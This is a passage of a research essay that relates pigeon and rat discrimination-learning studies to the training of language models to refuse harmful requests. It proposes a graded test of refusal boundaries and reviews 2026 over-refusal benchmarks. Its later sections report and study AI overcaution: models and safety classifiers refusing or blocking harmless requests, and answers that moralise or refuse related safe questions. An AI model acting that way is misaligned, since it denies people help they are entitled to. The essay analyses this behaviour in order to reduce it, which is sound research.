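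Damron's own experiment also supports the lost-reward explanation. He trained pigeons with a vertical line as the S+ and a line tilted by 30 or 60 degrees as the S−, and varied how long they could eat when rewarded. He found no peak shift, but how lopsided the birds' response curves were, the behavioural contrast and the attempts to escape the S− all depended on how much reward the birds lost and how different the two lines were.

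However, lost rewards can't be the whole explanation. Grusec's errorless birds earned nothing during S−, just like the birds that had learned with errors, yet they showed almost no shift. Something about how they learned must have made a difference.

### Is S− really neutral after errorless learning?

The most serious challenge to Terrace's claim that S− remains neutral is *Inhibitory Control and Errorless Discrimination Learning* (Karpicke and Hearst, 1975). Karpicke and Hearst used Terrace's fading procedure to teach pigeons to peck a white key but not a coloured one (S−), which was red for some birds and green for others. They then tested the birds on a range of colours. White light has no single wavelength, so training with it shouldn't make a bird favour any of these colours. If the birds pecked least at S− and more at colours further from it, the likely reason would be inhibition spreading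 from S−.

Most of the errorless birds pecked least at S−. Terrace had found flat curves in similar tests, with no dip at S−, and took this as evidence that errorless learning creates no inhibition. Karpicke and Hearst attribute his result to a floor effect. Terrace gave no food during his test, and his errorless birds hardly pecked at any colour. With pecking already near zero, even strong inhibition at S− could not have produced a visible dip. Karpicke and Hearst rewarded some pecks at every colour, which kept the birds pecking enough for a dip to show.

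Their explanation is convincing, since a flat line at zero is poor evidence that a bird feels the same about every colour. But it rests on only the 9 of 61 pigeons that learned errorlessly, and those nine may have been unusually cautious or quick to learn.

Inhibition after errorless learning is compatible with Grusec's finding of almost no peak shift if the inhibition is weak. In the earlier example of Spence's account, with S− at 1, the animal needed inhibition of about 0.6 at S− to hold back, which moved the peak to −0.35. Suppose that early fading keeps the tendency to peck from spreading as far, so that the excitatory gradient has a width of 0.5 instead of 1. Excitation at S− is then 0.14, so inhibition of 0.14 is enough to cancel it. The peak moves only to about −0.02, a shift too small to detect in a pigeon.

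This would also explain why late introduction causes so many errors. After weeks of pecking at S+ alone, a bird may have a strong tendency to peck at similar colours, which it must then unlearn when S− appears. Nobody in these experiments measured the width of the excitatory gradient before S− appeared, so this remains a guess. But Rilling reported in 1977 that errorless learning can produce the same by-products as conventional training, though perhaps in a weaker form, which also fits a difference of degree between the two.

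Animals can certainly learn a discrimination with very few errors, as Terrace claimed. Researchers still dispute whether errors cause peak shift, and his claim that S− remains neutral without errors is probably wrong.

In at least one task, learning without errors didn't change how pigeons responded to stimuli between the trained ones. In *Errorless learning of a conditional temporal discrimination*, Arantes and Machado (2011) trained pigeons to peck a red key on the left after a 2-second signal and a green key on the right after a 10-second signal. One group learned by trial and error, while the other learned by an errorless procedure and made significantly fewer errors. The two groups responded similarly to signals of intermediate length. The errorless procedure did seem to make the birds' memory more robust, since a delay between a long signal and the choice disrupted their performance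 less.

### Reversing what the animal has learned

Errorless learning can be a serious disadvantage if the trainer later needs to change the rule. Marsh and Johnson (1968), in *Discrimination reversal following learning without "errors"*, taught pigeons a discrimination with Terrace's procedure and then swapped the two stimuli, so that only pecking the old S− earned food. The birds stopped pecking the old S+ about as readily as a control group. But most of them never pecked the old S− during five days of reversal training, so they didn't discover that it now earned food.

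A pigeon that doesn't peck at S− can't learn from reward, because it has to peck before it can receive any. A bird that learned with errors has pecked at S− before, and may try again when its usual source of food stops. The errorless birds' continued failure to peck at S− is also some evidence against the idea that it was neutral to them, though they may have had no aversion to it and simply never acquired the habit of pecking it.

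Later experiments suggest that the problem depends on the task. *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* (1976) compared three pigeons for which the S− was faded in early, two of which learned errorlessly, with three for which it was introduced late and abruptly. After the reversal, the two groups pecked at the old S− at about the same rate, except for one bird from the fading group that took much longer to start. The study concludes that errorless learning slows reversal, but one slow bird is weak evidence for that.

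Arantes and Machado also reversed their discrimination, and found that errorless and trial-and-error birds performed similarly. Their pigeons chose between two keys on each trial, so a bird that kept choosing the wrong key went unrewarded and could try the other. Marsh and Johnson's birds, by contrast, could respond to the old S− by doing nothing. The same reasoning may apply to a 1978 experiment in which Robinson and Storm taught 18 first-grade children to choose between red and green, then reversed the correct colour twice. Children taught with a graded procedure or verbal instructions made fewer errors than those who learned by trial and error.

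Errorless learning is therefore most likely to be hard to undo when the learner can avoid S− completely and can discover that S− has changed only by responding to it. Even a large reward for responding to the old S− then has no effect until something else makes the animal try it.

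## Do easy cases prepare a learner for hard ones?

Animals that begin with an easy discrimination often learn a hard one along the same dimension better than animals that practise the hard one throughout. Psychologists call this the easy-to-hard effect, or transfer along a continuum, and they had found it before Terrace used fading to prevent errors. Curricula for language models rest on the same idea. The two main explanations for the effect make different predictions about which easy examples should help.

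### Dogs, rats and people

In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes a dog that got food after seeing a white paper circle but not after seeing a pale grey one, No. 10 on a scale of 50 shades from white to black. After 75 presentations of the grey circle, the dog still salivated to both. The experimenters then switched to a much darker grey, No. 35, which the dog soon learned to tell from white, and worked back through Nos. 25 and 15. When they returned to No. 10, the dog learned that too, after only 20 presentations of the four greys in total.

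A second dog still could not tell a circle from an almost round ellipse after 70 presentations. It succeeded after working through flatter ellipses first, which took 18 presentations in all. In a third example, the first and easiest ellipse took 24 presentations and the next two took three each, so most of the training was on the first step.

Neither of the first two dogs was compared with an animal that kept training on the hard task, and their early failures may have taught them something that only showed later. Lawrence made that comparison in 1952. *An easy-to-hard effect after nonreinforced preexposure in a sweetness discrimination* (Sanjuán, Nelson and Alonso, 2014) describes two of his four groups. Both had to learn which of two similar grey boxes contained food. One group trained on those greys throughout, while the other began with two greys that differed more in brightness. The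 second group did better on the similar greys, even though it had practised on them less. It needed only 25 easy trials according to Walker (1970), in *Changes in Irrelevant Cues and Transfer Along the Auditory Intensity Continuum*, or 30 according to Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues, in *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning*.

Other researchers have found the effect in pigeons and octopuses, and in people learning to classify faces, mammograms and birdsong. *The Easy-to-Hard Effect in Human (Homo sapiens) and Rat (Rattus norvegicus)* (2008) compared gradual training with long practice on very similar sounds. People improved with either method, but those who trained gradually were more accurate and generalized more, despite much less practice with the hardest sounds. Rats improved less than people but also benefited from gradual training.

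These results don't establish whether the order of practice matters, since some easy practice could be useful at any point. An experiment with birdsong by Wisniewski and colleagues suggests that it does. People who moved from easy to hard discriminations did best, and those who moved from hard to easy did worst. Groups that got a random order or only hard discriminations fell in between.

### Learning what to attend to

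Lawrence thought that easy training draws an animal's attention to the relevant dimension. A rat choosing between two boxes might go by their brightness, position or smell. If the boxes are nearly the same shade of grey, the rat has little chance to discover that brightness predicts food. If the shades are very different, it can discover this quickly and then look for smaller differences.

Mackintosh developed this idea into a general theory in which animals attend to whatever best predicts the outcome. He also argued that a harder discrimination makes an animal more likely to attend to irrelevant features. If attention is the whole explanation, a trainer can make the first examples as extreme as possible, as long as they differ in the feature that matters later.

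### Overlapping gradients

Logan proposed a different explanation in 1966, based on Spence's gradients of excitation and inhibition. The gradients from training on an easy pair extend to the stimuli between its two members, so the learner may already favour the correct choice when the hard pair appears.

Suppose that the hard S− is at −0.25 on some dimension and the hard S+ at 0.25. The animal trains on a pair at −a and a, which produces an inhibitory and an excitatory gradient, both Gaussian with a height and width of 1. The difference between its tendencies to respond to the two hard stimuli is then

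$$D(a) = 2\left[e^{-(a-0.25)^2/2} - e^{-(a+0.25)^2/2}\right]$$

A larger difference should make the hard pair easier to tell apart.

| Training pair | Difference between the hard stimuli |
|---|---|
| ±0.25 (the hard pair itself) | 0.24 |
| ±0.5 | 0.43 |
| ±1 | 0.59 |
| ±1.5 | 0.48 |
| ±2 | 0.27 |
| ±3 | 0.04 |

Training on the hard pair produces a difference of only 0.24 between its two stimuli, because the gradients overlap almost completely and largely cancel out. Training on a pair at ±1 raises the difference to 0.59, because the hard stimuli then fall on the steep sides of both gradients. With a pair at ±3, hardly any of the learning generalizes to the hard stimuli in the middle. Once the easy pair is beyond about ±2.1, training on it helps less with the hard discrimination than the same amount of training on the hard pair.

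Lawrence split his rats' training between the two pairs. If half the training builds gradients half as high, an animal that spends equal time on ±1 and ±0.25 ends up with a difference of 0.41, still well above 0.24.

The example simplifies considerably by treating each pair as producing gradients of the same height. *Transfer Along a Continuum* (McLaren and Suret, 2000) gives a more realistic version based on the overlapping elements described earlier. Two similar stimuli share most of their strongly active elements, so learning is slow. An easier pair shares fewer elements, and training on it strengthens or weakens the elements that distinguish the hard stimuli. Training on the hard pair may still succeed, but it takes longer.

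Logan's own results don't fit the simple example perfectly. He trained rats to press a bar for one tone and not for another, and Walker reports that the benefit of easy training was greatest when only the rewarded tone changed between the easy and hard stages. In the example, moving only S+ out to 1 gives a difference of 0.41, less than the 0.59 from moving both stimuli. Logan's result could be explained if inhibition spread much less widely than excitation, but the tilted-line experiment described earlier suggests the opposite.

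### Separating the two explanations

Reversing the rule when the hard pair appears is one way to test the explanations. Suppose a rat learns to choose the darker of two very different greys, and must then choose the lighter of two similar ones. Attention to brightness should still help, but the gradients should now favour the wrong grey.

Results conflict on whether easy training helps when the rule is later reversed. Edmunds, Wills and Milton (2017), in *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning*, cite a 1970 experiment by Mackintosh and Little in which pigeons benefited from easy training despite a reversal, and a later one with the same result in people. Turney (1976), in *The easy-to-hard effect*, found lasting harm in rats. His rats first learned to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, then had to choose between stripes tilted at 30 and 60 degrees.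 When the rule stayed the same, they did far better than rats trained only on the tilted stripes, and their accuracy didn't drop noticeably on the day of the switch. When the rule was reversed, they chose the wrong stripes and remained worse than the control group for all ten days of hard training.

Turney also ran an experiment in which the gradients could not help. After learning to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones, 32 rats had to tell stripes leaning 60 degrees to the right from stripes leaning 60 degrees to the left. The two slants differ from horizontal by the same angle, and from vertical by the same angle, so the earlier training should have favored neither. Attention to orientation should still have helped, but these rats did no better than 16 that had trained only on the hard pair, and if anything slightly worse.

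Turney concluded that attention contributed little to the effect. But his rats may have learned to attend to how steep the stripes were, which would not help them tell apart two equally steep patterns. So the experiment is better evidence against a role for attention to orientation in general than against a role for attention to a more specific feature.

The best evidence for the role of attention comes from people. Pashler and Mozer (2012), in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, told students to sort tones by duration or lines by length. Some practised on the hard pair throughout, while others started with larger differences. In the final test on tones, the two groups scored 66.1% and 67.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting with larger differences gave no reliable benefit for lines either, whether the task adapted to each student's mistakes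 or became harder on a fixed schedule.

In the next experiment, students had to sort cartoon demons into two types that differed only in horn height. Eye size, shading and the presence of a nose varied at random, and nobody told the students which feature mattered. Those who started with large differences in horn height scored 69.0% on the final test. Those who had seen only small differences scored 49.0%, which is no better than guessing. The easy examples seem to have helped by showing students what to look at.

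Wisniewski and colleagues found that starting with easy examples helped even when people already knew what to listen for. They told participants to classify sounds as fast or slow, and each person heard sounds in a low and a high range of pitch. In one range the differences in speed started large and became smaller, and in the other they were small throughout. People did better in the range where they had started with easy examples. If easy examples only drew attention to speed, they should have helped equally in both ranges. A second experiment repeated this result with a new task, using both the trained sounds and shorter ones.

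The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. In their first experiment, Wisniewski and colleagues analysed data from only 20 people and found a moderate effect that narrowly reached statistical significance. Pashler and Mozer's result for tones was compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to a benefit of six percentage points. Easy examples may help a lot when the learner doesn't yet know which feature matters, and less once it does.

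Some researchers suggest that easy examples sharpen the learner's perception of the stimuli, even without reward or instruction. McLaren and Suret tested this with pairs of photographs that they blended into each other in ten steps. Practice at sorting two fairly different blends helped students sort two very similar ones. Merely looking at the fairly different blends didn't help more than looking at the similar ones.

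In Sanjuán and colleagues' experiments, exposure to an easy pair of stimuli helped rats learn a harder discrimination, even without training on the easy pair. Some rats drank 1% and 10% sugar solutions on alternate days, without any consequence. All the rats then had to learn whether a 4% or a 7% solution would be followed by illness. Those that had drunk the 1% and 10% solutions eventually learned this better than rats that had already drunk the 4% and 7% solutions. The groups had only six or eight rats each, but the result appeared in two experiments. Gradients from earlier illness can't explain it, because the first solutions had never preceded illness.

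### When easy training is too easy

The gradient explanation predicts that very easy examples will do little for a hard discrimination, and some experiments agree. *Differences in the Time Course of Learning* describes people learning to distinguish spiral patterns at different angles. Those who trained on an easy pair were almost perfect from the first session. They improved on the hard pair, but less than people who had trained on it directly. *Use of auditory learning to manage listening problems in children* reports that people also learned less from training with sounds when it was so easy that they made almost no mistakes, perhaps because they didn't have to listen closely. In the same study, people learned well from very difficult training, and even from trying to distinguish identical sounds, so a learner doesn't always need easy examples first.

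Walker found no clear benefit from easy training for rats learning to distinguish sounds by loudness. His groups had only two to four rats, and he thought the rats might have needed more easy training.

It would be convenient if a simple ratio told trainers how easy the first examples should be. The following comparison suggests that it doesn't.

| Experiment | Easy pair | Hard pair | Easy gap ÷ hard gap | Result of easy training |
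|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turney, rats | Stripes at 0° and 90° | 30° and 60° | 3 | Better than hard training |
| McLaren and Suret, people | Blended faces 6 steps apart | 2 steps apart | 3 | Better than hard training |
| Sanjuán and colleagues, rats | 1% and 10% sugar | 4% and 7% sugar | 3 | Better than exposure to hard pair |
| Walker, rats | 60 and 80 decibels | 60 and 66, or 60 and 69 decibels | 3.3 or 2.2 | No clear benefit |
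| *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, people | Spirals at 10° and 80° | 35° and 55° | 3.5 | Worse than hard training |

In the worked example, the best easy pair is four times as far apart as the hard pair, a larger ratio than any in the table. But the best ratio depends on the width of the gradients. With gradients half as wide, the same easy pair at ±1 would separate the hard stimuli by about 0.56, compared with 0.79 for training on the hard pair itself. An easy pair that helps a learner who generalizes broadly may therefore be too easy for one who already makes fine distinctions. Among other differences between the experiments, the people who trained on easy spirals got no training on the hard pair before the final test, whereas the learners in the other experiments did.

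Moving through intermediate steps, as Pavlov did, reduces the risk of choosing badly. In the example, training at ±3 gives a difference of only 0.04 between the hard stimuli but 0.27 between stimuli at ±1. Training at ±3 therefore partly teaches the intermediate pair, and training on that pair is good preparation for the hard one.

### Starting with the hard cases

Easy examples could do harm if they let the learner succeed with a rule that fails on hard ones. Spiering and Ashby (2008), in *Initial Training With Difficult Items Facilitates Information Integration*, reported such a case. People had to sort striped patches into two categories by combining the width of the stripes with their angle. Those who began with the hardest patches did better than those who began with the easiest, both on the medium-difficulty patches that came next and on a final test of all the patches. The advantage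 didn't appear for categories that a simple rule could separate.

Spiering and Ashby explained this with a theory that people have two competing ways of learning. They first try rules they can put into words, and switch to a slower, less conscious method only when those rules fail. A rule based only on stripe width was right for all the easy patches but only about 60% of the hard ones, so people who started with easy patches had no reason to give it up.

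Edmunds and colleagues expected to reproduce the result but failed in four experiments with 176 students in total. The first three experiments had only two stages. Students trained on easy or hard patterns, then moved on to patterns of medium difficulty or a mixture of all levels. The fourth repeated the whole original design. In every experiment, the group that started with easy patterns did slightly better in the second stage, by about 1 to 3.5 percentage points, but no difference was statistically significant. A Bayesian analysis, which can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, favoured no effect each time.

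In the final test of the fourth experiment, the group that had moved from hard to easy patterns scored about five percentage points higher, but the evidence was too weak to show whether the difference was real. If it was, the cause may have been the group's most recent training rather than its first, because it had just practised the easy patterns.

Edmunds and colleagues also estimated which strategy each student was using. In three of the four experiments, most students who saw easy patterns in the first stage seemed to use a simple rule, much as Spiering and Ashby had supposed. But most of them switched to combining both features in the second stage, when they saw patterns for which the simple rule often failed and got feedback on their answers.

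## What do these findings predict for alignment data?

Peak shift, errorless learning and the easy-to-hard effect lead to five predictions about language models. Two concern the order of training examples: fading in borderline requests should reduce exaggeration, and clear cases should come before close ones. The other three concern only which examples the developer includes, so they should hold whatever order the examples come in. In all five, the response is refusal, so harmful prompts are the S+ and harmless prompts are the S−.

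### Over-refusal is not a peak shift

The seven requests below run from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The developer wants the model to answer the first three and refuse the rest, but trains it only on requests 1, 2, 4 and 5.

| Step | Request | Correct response | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does a phone work out where it is? | Answer | Yes |
| 2 | How can I find my own lost phone? | Answer | Yes |
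| 3 | How can I see where my eight-year-old's phone is? | Answer | No |
| 4 | How can I see where my wife's phone is without telling her? | Refuse | Yes |
| 5 | How can I hide a tracker in my ex-wife's car? | Refuse | Yes |
| 6 | How can I find the refuge where my ex-wife is staying? | Refuse | No |
| 7 | How can I find that refuge so that I can hurt her? | Refuse | No |

A model that turns away the parent at step 3 is over-refusing, but it isn't showing a peak shift. Step 3 lies between S− and S+, like the ambiguous cues that Roelofs and colleagues discuss, and a peak shift would appear at steps 6 and 7, beyond the harmful training examples. Spence's account predicts that adding a close S− will shift the peak outward while making over-refusal rarer.

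What matters at step 3 is where the boundary lies and how steep it is. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, describe the ideal as a sharp split, with refusal of every prohibited prompt and no others. A trained model's refusal probability changes more smoothly and can spill over onto harmless prompts near the split. We can write the probability of refusal at step x as

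$$P(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{x-b}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The boundary b is the step at which the model refuses half the time. A smaller s makes the curve steeper.

Signal detection theory separates the same two properties. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, take the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, H, and the share of harmless ones, F, and calculate

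$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where z is the inverse of Φ. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. If we compare steps 2 and 4, then d′ = 2/s and c = (b − 3)/s, so d′ depends only on the steepness of the boundary. Three imaginary models show the difference.

| Model | Refusal at step 2 | Refusal at step 4 | d′ | c | Predicted refusal at step 3 |
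|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 90% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 65% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 35% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0.00 | 50% |

Replacing model A with model B would cut over-refusal by two thirds at step 2, but only because B refuses less overall. B is no better than A at distinguishing the requests, while model C is better. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, mainly changed c. If a new training order also changes only c, the developer could probably have achieved the same result by rewriting the system prompt.

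Peak shift has a closer parallel in how cautious the model's answers are. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-level scale of refusal severity. Level 1 is a direct answer, level 3 a plain refusal, and level 5 a response that moralizes, ends the conversation or refuses even safe requests related to the original one. If a developer's preference pairs favour plain refusals over direct answers to harmful requests, and the model ends up favouring level 5, its preference has shifted past level 3, away from level 1, as the peak of responding did in Hanson's pigeons. The parallel is imperfect because the levels aren't evenly spaced and level 5 covers several different faults. But a peak shift would do most damage by exaggerating caution, since a developer has little reason to mind especially firm refusals at steps 6 and 7.

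### The five predictions

| Prediction | Concerns | Animal finding | Measurement | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on harmful prompts alone makes a model refuse their harmless neighbours | Choice of examples | Animals trained only on S+ respond to similar stimuli on both sides | Change in refusal at steps 1–3 | Refusal rises at steps 4 and 5 but not at step 3 |
| Adding close harmless prompts steepens the boundary and moves the strongest refusal beyond the trained examples | Choice of examples | A close S− suppresses responding near it and shifts the peak | d′ between steps 2 and 4; severity at steps 6 and 7 compared with step 5 | Close harmless prompts raise d′ no more than distant ones, or severity beyond step 5 is no greater than after harmful-only training |
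| Fading in borderline examples reduces errors and exaggeration but makes later revision harder | Order | Errorless pigeons showed almost no peak shift, and most failed to learn one reversal | Refusals of harmless prompts during training; severity afterwards; examples needed to learn a new policy | Fading leaves errors or severity as high as shuffling does, or revision is just as quick |
| Clear cases first, then closer ones, improve judgement of new borderline cases, unless the first cases are too clear | Order | An easy discrimination often helps with a later hard one | d′ for close requests on new topics | Shuffled training does as well, however clear the first cases are |
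| Contrasts on both sides of the desired behaviour prevent exaggeration | Choice of examples | With an S− on each side, responding peaks at S+ | Severity after training with rejected answers on one side or both | Exaggeration is just as great with contrasts on both sides |

Training a model to refuse using only harmful requests should make refusal spread to harmless ones, because the data includes no examples of requests it should answer. But a language model may already have a firm habit of answering harmless questions, which could limit the spread as inhibition does in animals. Refusal should therefore spread furthest in models with little previous training in being helpful.

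The earlier Spence example suggests why the harmless prompts need to be close to the harmful ones. An S− at a distance of 3 reduces the response at 1 only from 0.61 to 0.53, while an S− at 1 reduces it to 0.01. The S− at 1 also steepens the fall from S+ to that point, from 0.39 to 0.63, as predicted. A developer could therefore add thousands of ordinary questions about cooking and grammar without helping the parent at step 3. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) sets up a suitable comparison between general instruction data and harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones.

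The boundary could become steeper without the outward shift, for instance if the model follows a rule, as many people did with the green and blue colours. Refusal may also become firmer at steps 6 and 7 because of intensity alone, so the fair comparison is with a model trained only on harmful prompts.

The prediction about fading has the weakest animal evidence of the five, because psychologists still dispute whether errors cause peak shift, and reversal was harder in only some experiments. The idea of an error also doesn't carry over directly to supervised fine-tuning, because the model gives no answers of its own during training and so can't make an unrewarded response as a pigeon does. Researchers can pause training and count how often the model refuses harmless prompts, but these refusals have no consequences for the model, whereas refusals during reinforcement learning do.

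Revision should also depend on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the new answer, so it avoids the problem of Marsh and Johnson's pigeons, most of which never tried the newly correct response. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce the new answer before training can reward it. Suppose a new policy requires the model to refuse some requests it used to answer, and the model writes eight responses to each prompt. If it refuses such requests 5% of the time, about a third of these prompts will yield at least one refusal to reward. If fading has reduced the rate to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of the prompts will.

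If training starts with clear cases, the hard part is choosing how clear they should be. In *Easy-to-hard effects in perceptual learning*, Church, Mercado and colleagues (2019) set the difficulty of training relative to each person's threshold and found that starting at an intermediate level helped more than starting with very easy or very difficult trials. A developer would likewise have to choose the first examples according to what the model can already distinguish. If easy examples mainly show a learner what to look for, large models may gain little from them, because pretraining has probably taught them a good deal about which features make a request harmful.

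The case for contrasts on both sides is stronger, because they should work whether the model relies on similarity or on a rule. A rejected answer that is too cautious contradicts the rule that more caution is always better. With contrasts on both sides, people's average responses peaked at the S+ in both of Alcalá and colleagues' experiments. Alcalá and colleagues also cite a study by Ng and colleagues that found no peak shift either.

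The developer would write two preference pairs for each harmful request, one rejecting an answer that complies and the other rejecting an answer that lectures the user. The two rejected answers should be about equally far from the desired one. In the worked example, a second S− at −1 brings the peak back from −0.35 to 0, but one at −2 brings it back only to about −0.16. A wildly overcautious answer may therefore teach the model little about mild overcaution.

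### A direct test

The test needs several hundred topics, each with seven graded requests like those above. Researchers would train on some topics and test on others, so that a model couldn't succeed by memorizing prompts. People would rank the requests within each topic, and the researchers would keep length and vocabulary similar across steps. Otherwise a model might learn that short questions are safe, much as a child might find the correct triangle by its brightness.

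Existing datasets are usually coarser than this. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) describes one with 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, so it has only one level between the extremes. *RefusalBench* (2025) comes closer to measuring a gradient, although it varies the defects in a question's supporting material instead of the harmfulness of a request. On one of its datasets, GPT-4o refused 62.8% of questions with mild defects and o4-mini refused 17.8%. The two models refused questions with severe defects at similar rates, so a test using only severe cases would have missed the difference.

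Every model would see exactly the same examples once each, in one of four orders.

| Order | First half of training | Second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-first | Steps 1 and 5 | Steps 2 and 4 |
| Hard-first | Steps 2 and 4 | Steps 1 and 5 |
| Faded | Steps 4 and 5 mixed, with harmless requests mostly from step 1 | Steps 4 and 5 mixed, with harmless requests increasingly from step 2 |
| Shuffled | All four steps mixed | All four steps mixed |

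Easy-first training moves both harmful and harmless requests towards the boundary, while fading gradually moves only the harmless ones. A fifth order, with all the harmful requests before any harmless ones, would be useful because late introduction of S− caused most of the errors in pigeons.

A test of ordering needs to use the same examples in each order. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a model trained on the hardest half of a set of prompts, sorted from hardest to easiest, with one trained on a random half in random order. That design suits a study of which examples to select, but a difference between the two models could come from the selection or the order. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) is a better precedent because its main comparison changes only the approach to safety training and holds the architecture, the pretraining data and the rest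 of the training constant.

Equal compute means the same number of updates on the same amount of text. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, should also stay constant. Developers commonly lower it during training, which makes early examples change the model more than late ones and could look like an effect of order. The most recent examples may also have too much influence, as may have happened when Edmunds and colleagues tested students who had just practised easy patterns. Ending every run with the same short block of shuffled examples would reduce this influence.

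Each order needs to be tested with several seeds, meaning runs with different random starting conditions. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small models from 100 seeds per curriculum, and under one curriculum only 22 of the 100 models learned to generalize well. A researcher with one run could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. López-Ávila and colleagues used one seed for their much larger model, which is understandable given the cost.

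After training, the researchers would collect several answers to every test request and record both refusal and severity at all seven steps. They would need to record severity because every model may refuse nearly all the requests from step 5 upwards, in which case refusal rates alone would hide any peak. This would be the reverse of the floor effect in Terrace's pigeons. The models are easier to test than animals in one respect, because they don't learn from the test as long as the researchers leave their weights unchanged.

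The researchers should fit a curve to each run before averaging. If half the runs have a sharp boundary at step 2 and the other half have one at step 4, the average will rise gradually even though no individual model does.

Testing the predictions about the choice of examples requires additional datasets, all shuffled and trained on for the same number of updates. One would contain only harmful requests, another would add harmless requests from step 1, and a third would instead add harmless requests from step 2. A separate comparison would use two sets of preference pairs, one with rejected answers on one side and the other with rejected answers on both.

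Finally, the researchers would change the policy and retrain copies of every model. One version would prohibit requests at step 2, as a company might if it worried about people locating stolen phones. Another would allow requests at step 4, which would be reasonable for some medical topics but not for secretly tracking a spouse. Both versions are necessary because treating refusal as the response is a partly arbitrary choice. The researchers would use supervised fine-tuning for some copies and reinforcement learning for others, count how many examples each copy needs to answer 90% of requests correctly at the changed step, and check whether answers at the other steps get worse.

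### How to read the results

If all four orders give the same curves, order has no lasting effect in this setting, as Spence's account with fixed gradients predicts. The predictions about the choice of examples could still be right. Before concluding this, researchers should check that the models differed partway through training, to confirm that the orders gave them different experience.

If the curves were equally steep but in different positions, that would mean the training order changed the models' willingness to refuse without improving their judgement. A steeper curve after easy-first training than after shuffled or hard-first training would support the easy-to-hard effect. If easy-first and hard-first both beat shuffling by a similar amount, the benefit would more likely come from grouping examples of similar difficulty than from starting with the easy ones. A clear win for hard-first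 would be surprising, since Edmunds and colleagues concluded that the advantage reported for people who start with hard items was a false positive.

If severity rises at step 6 and falls at step 7, both beyond the training examples, the pattern would resemble the pigeons' peak shift and suggest that the model relies on similarity. It would also be a safety problem if the model refused the most extreme requests less reliably. If severity keeps rising to step 7, the result is harder to interpret, because a rule, an effect of intensity or a very broad gradient could produce it. Lee and Livesey faced a similar ambiguity with people, so they asked participants to rate how typical each stimulus was of the training stimuli. Someone using a rule should classify extreme stimuli confidently while recognizing that they look unfamiliar. For a model, researchers could compare its internal representations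 of the test and training requests. If refusal becomes firmer as the representations become less similar, a broad gradient is an unlikely explanation.

Faded training could reduce refusals of harmless prompts during training without reducing exaggeration afterwards. That result would count against the idea that errors cause the exaggeration. If the faded models are slow to learn a new policy only in reinforcement learning, it is probably because they rarely try the newly correct response. If they are equally slow in supervised fine-tuning, where the developer supplies that response, fading must have changed something else about what the model learned.

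## Do examples near the boundary stop a model from refusing harmless requests?

Adding harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones reduces over-refusal, but mostly for requests of the same kind. In several experiments from 2026, researchers changed the examples a model trained on and then counted its refusals of harmless requests. None ran the direct test described above, but their results bear on two of the predictions: that training on harmful prompts alone makes refusal spread to harmless ones, and that close harmless prompts make the boundary steeper.

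### Measuring over-refusal

Two common tests of over-refusal use harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. OR-Bench (Cui et al.) is larger and automatically generated. Another language model normally judges the responses. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a judge to sort responses into direct refusals, indirect refusals and answers, and counts both kinds of refusal.

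Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026. They refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so that benchmark is no longer much use for comparing them. OR-Bench-Hard, the most difficult part of OR-Bench, is still useful for this.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused on OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|
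| Claude Opus 5 | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% |

The figure for Opus 5 leaves out another 17.4% of the prompts, which a separate safety classifier blocked before the model could answer. Counting those, a user would have been refused or blocked on nearly a quarter of the prompts. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of the company's recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise reports that the model itself rarely over-refused, but that the classifiers around Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses.

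A low over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate for harmful requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful answers (−0.03). DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still answered 11.70% of the toxic ones unsafely. Within one developer's models, refusals of harmful and harmless requests can rise together. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. The change could reflect better judgement, a greater readiness to refuse, or both.

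A boundary pair is two prompts on the same topic that differ in intent, so that the model should answer one and refuse the other. Such pairs test both whether a model answers harmless requests and whether it refuses harmful ones. In an example from López-Ávila and colleagues, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously and deserves condemnation. Many people would consider that ordinary political speech, and López-Ávila and colleagues accept that whoever deploys the model chooses where to draw the line.

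### Refusal spreads a long way

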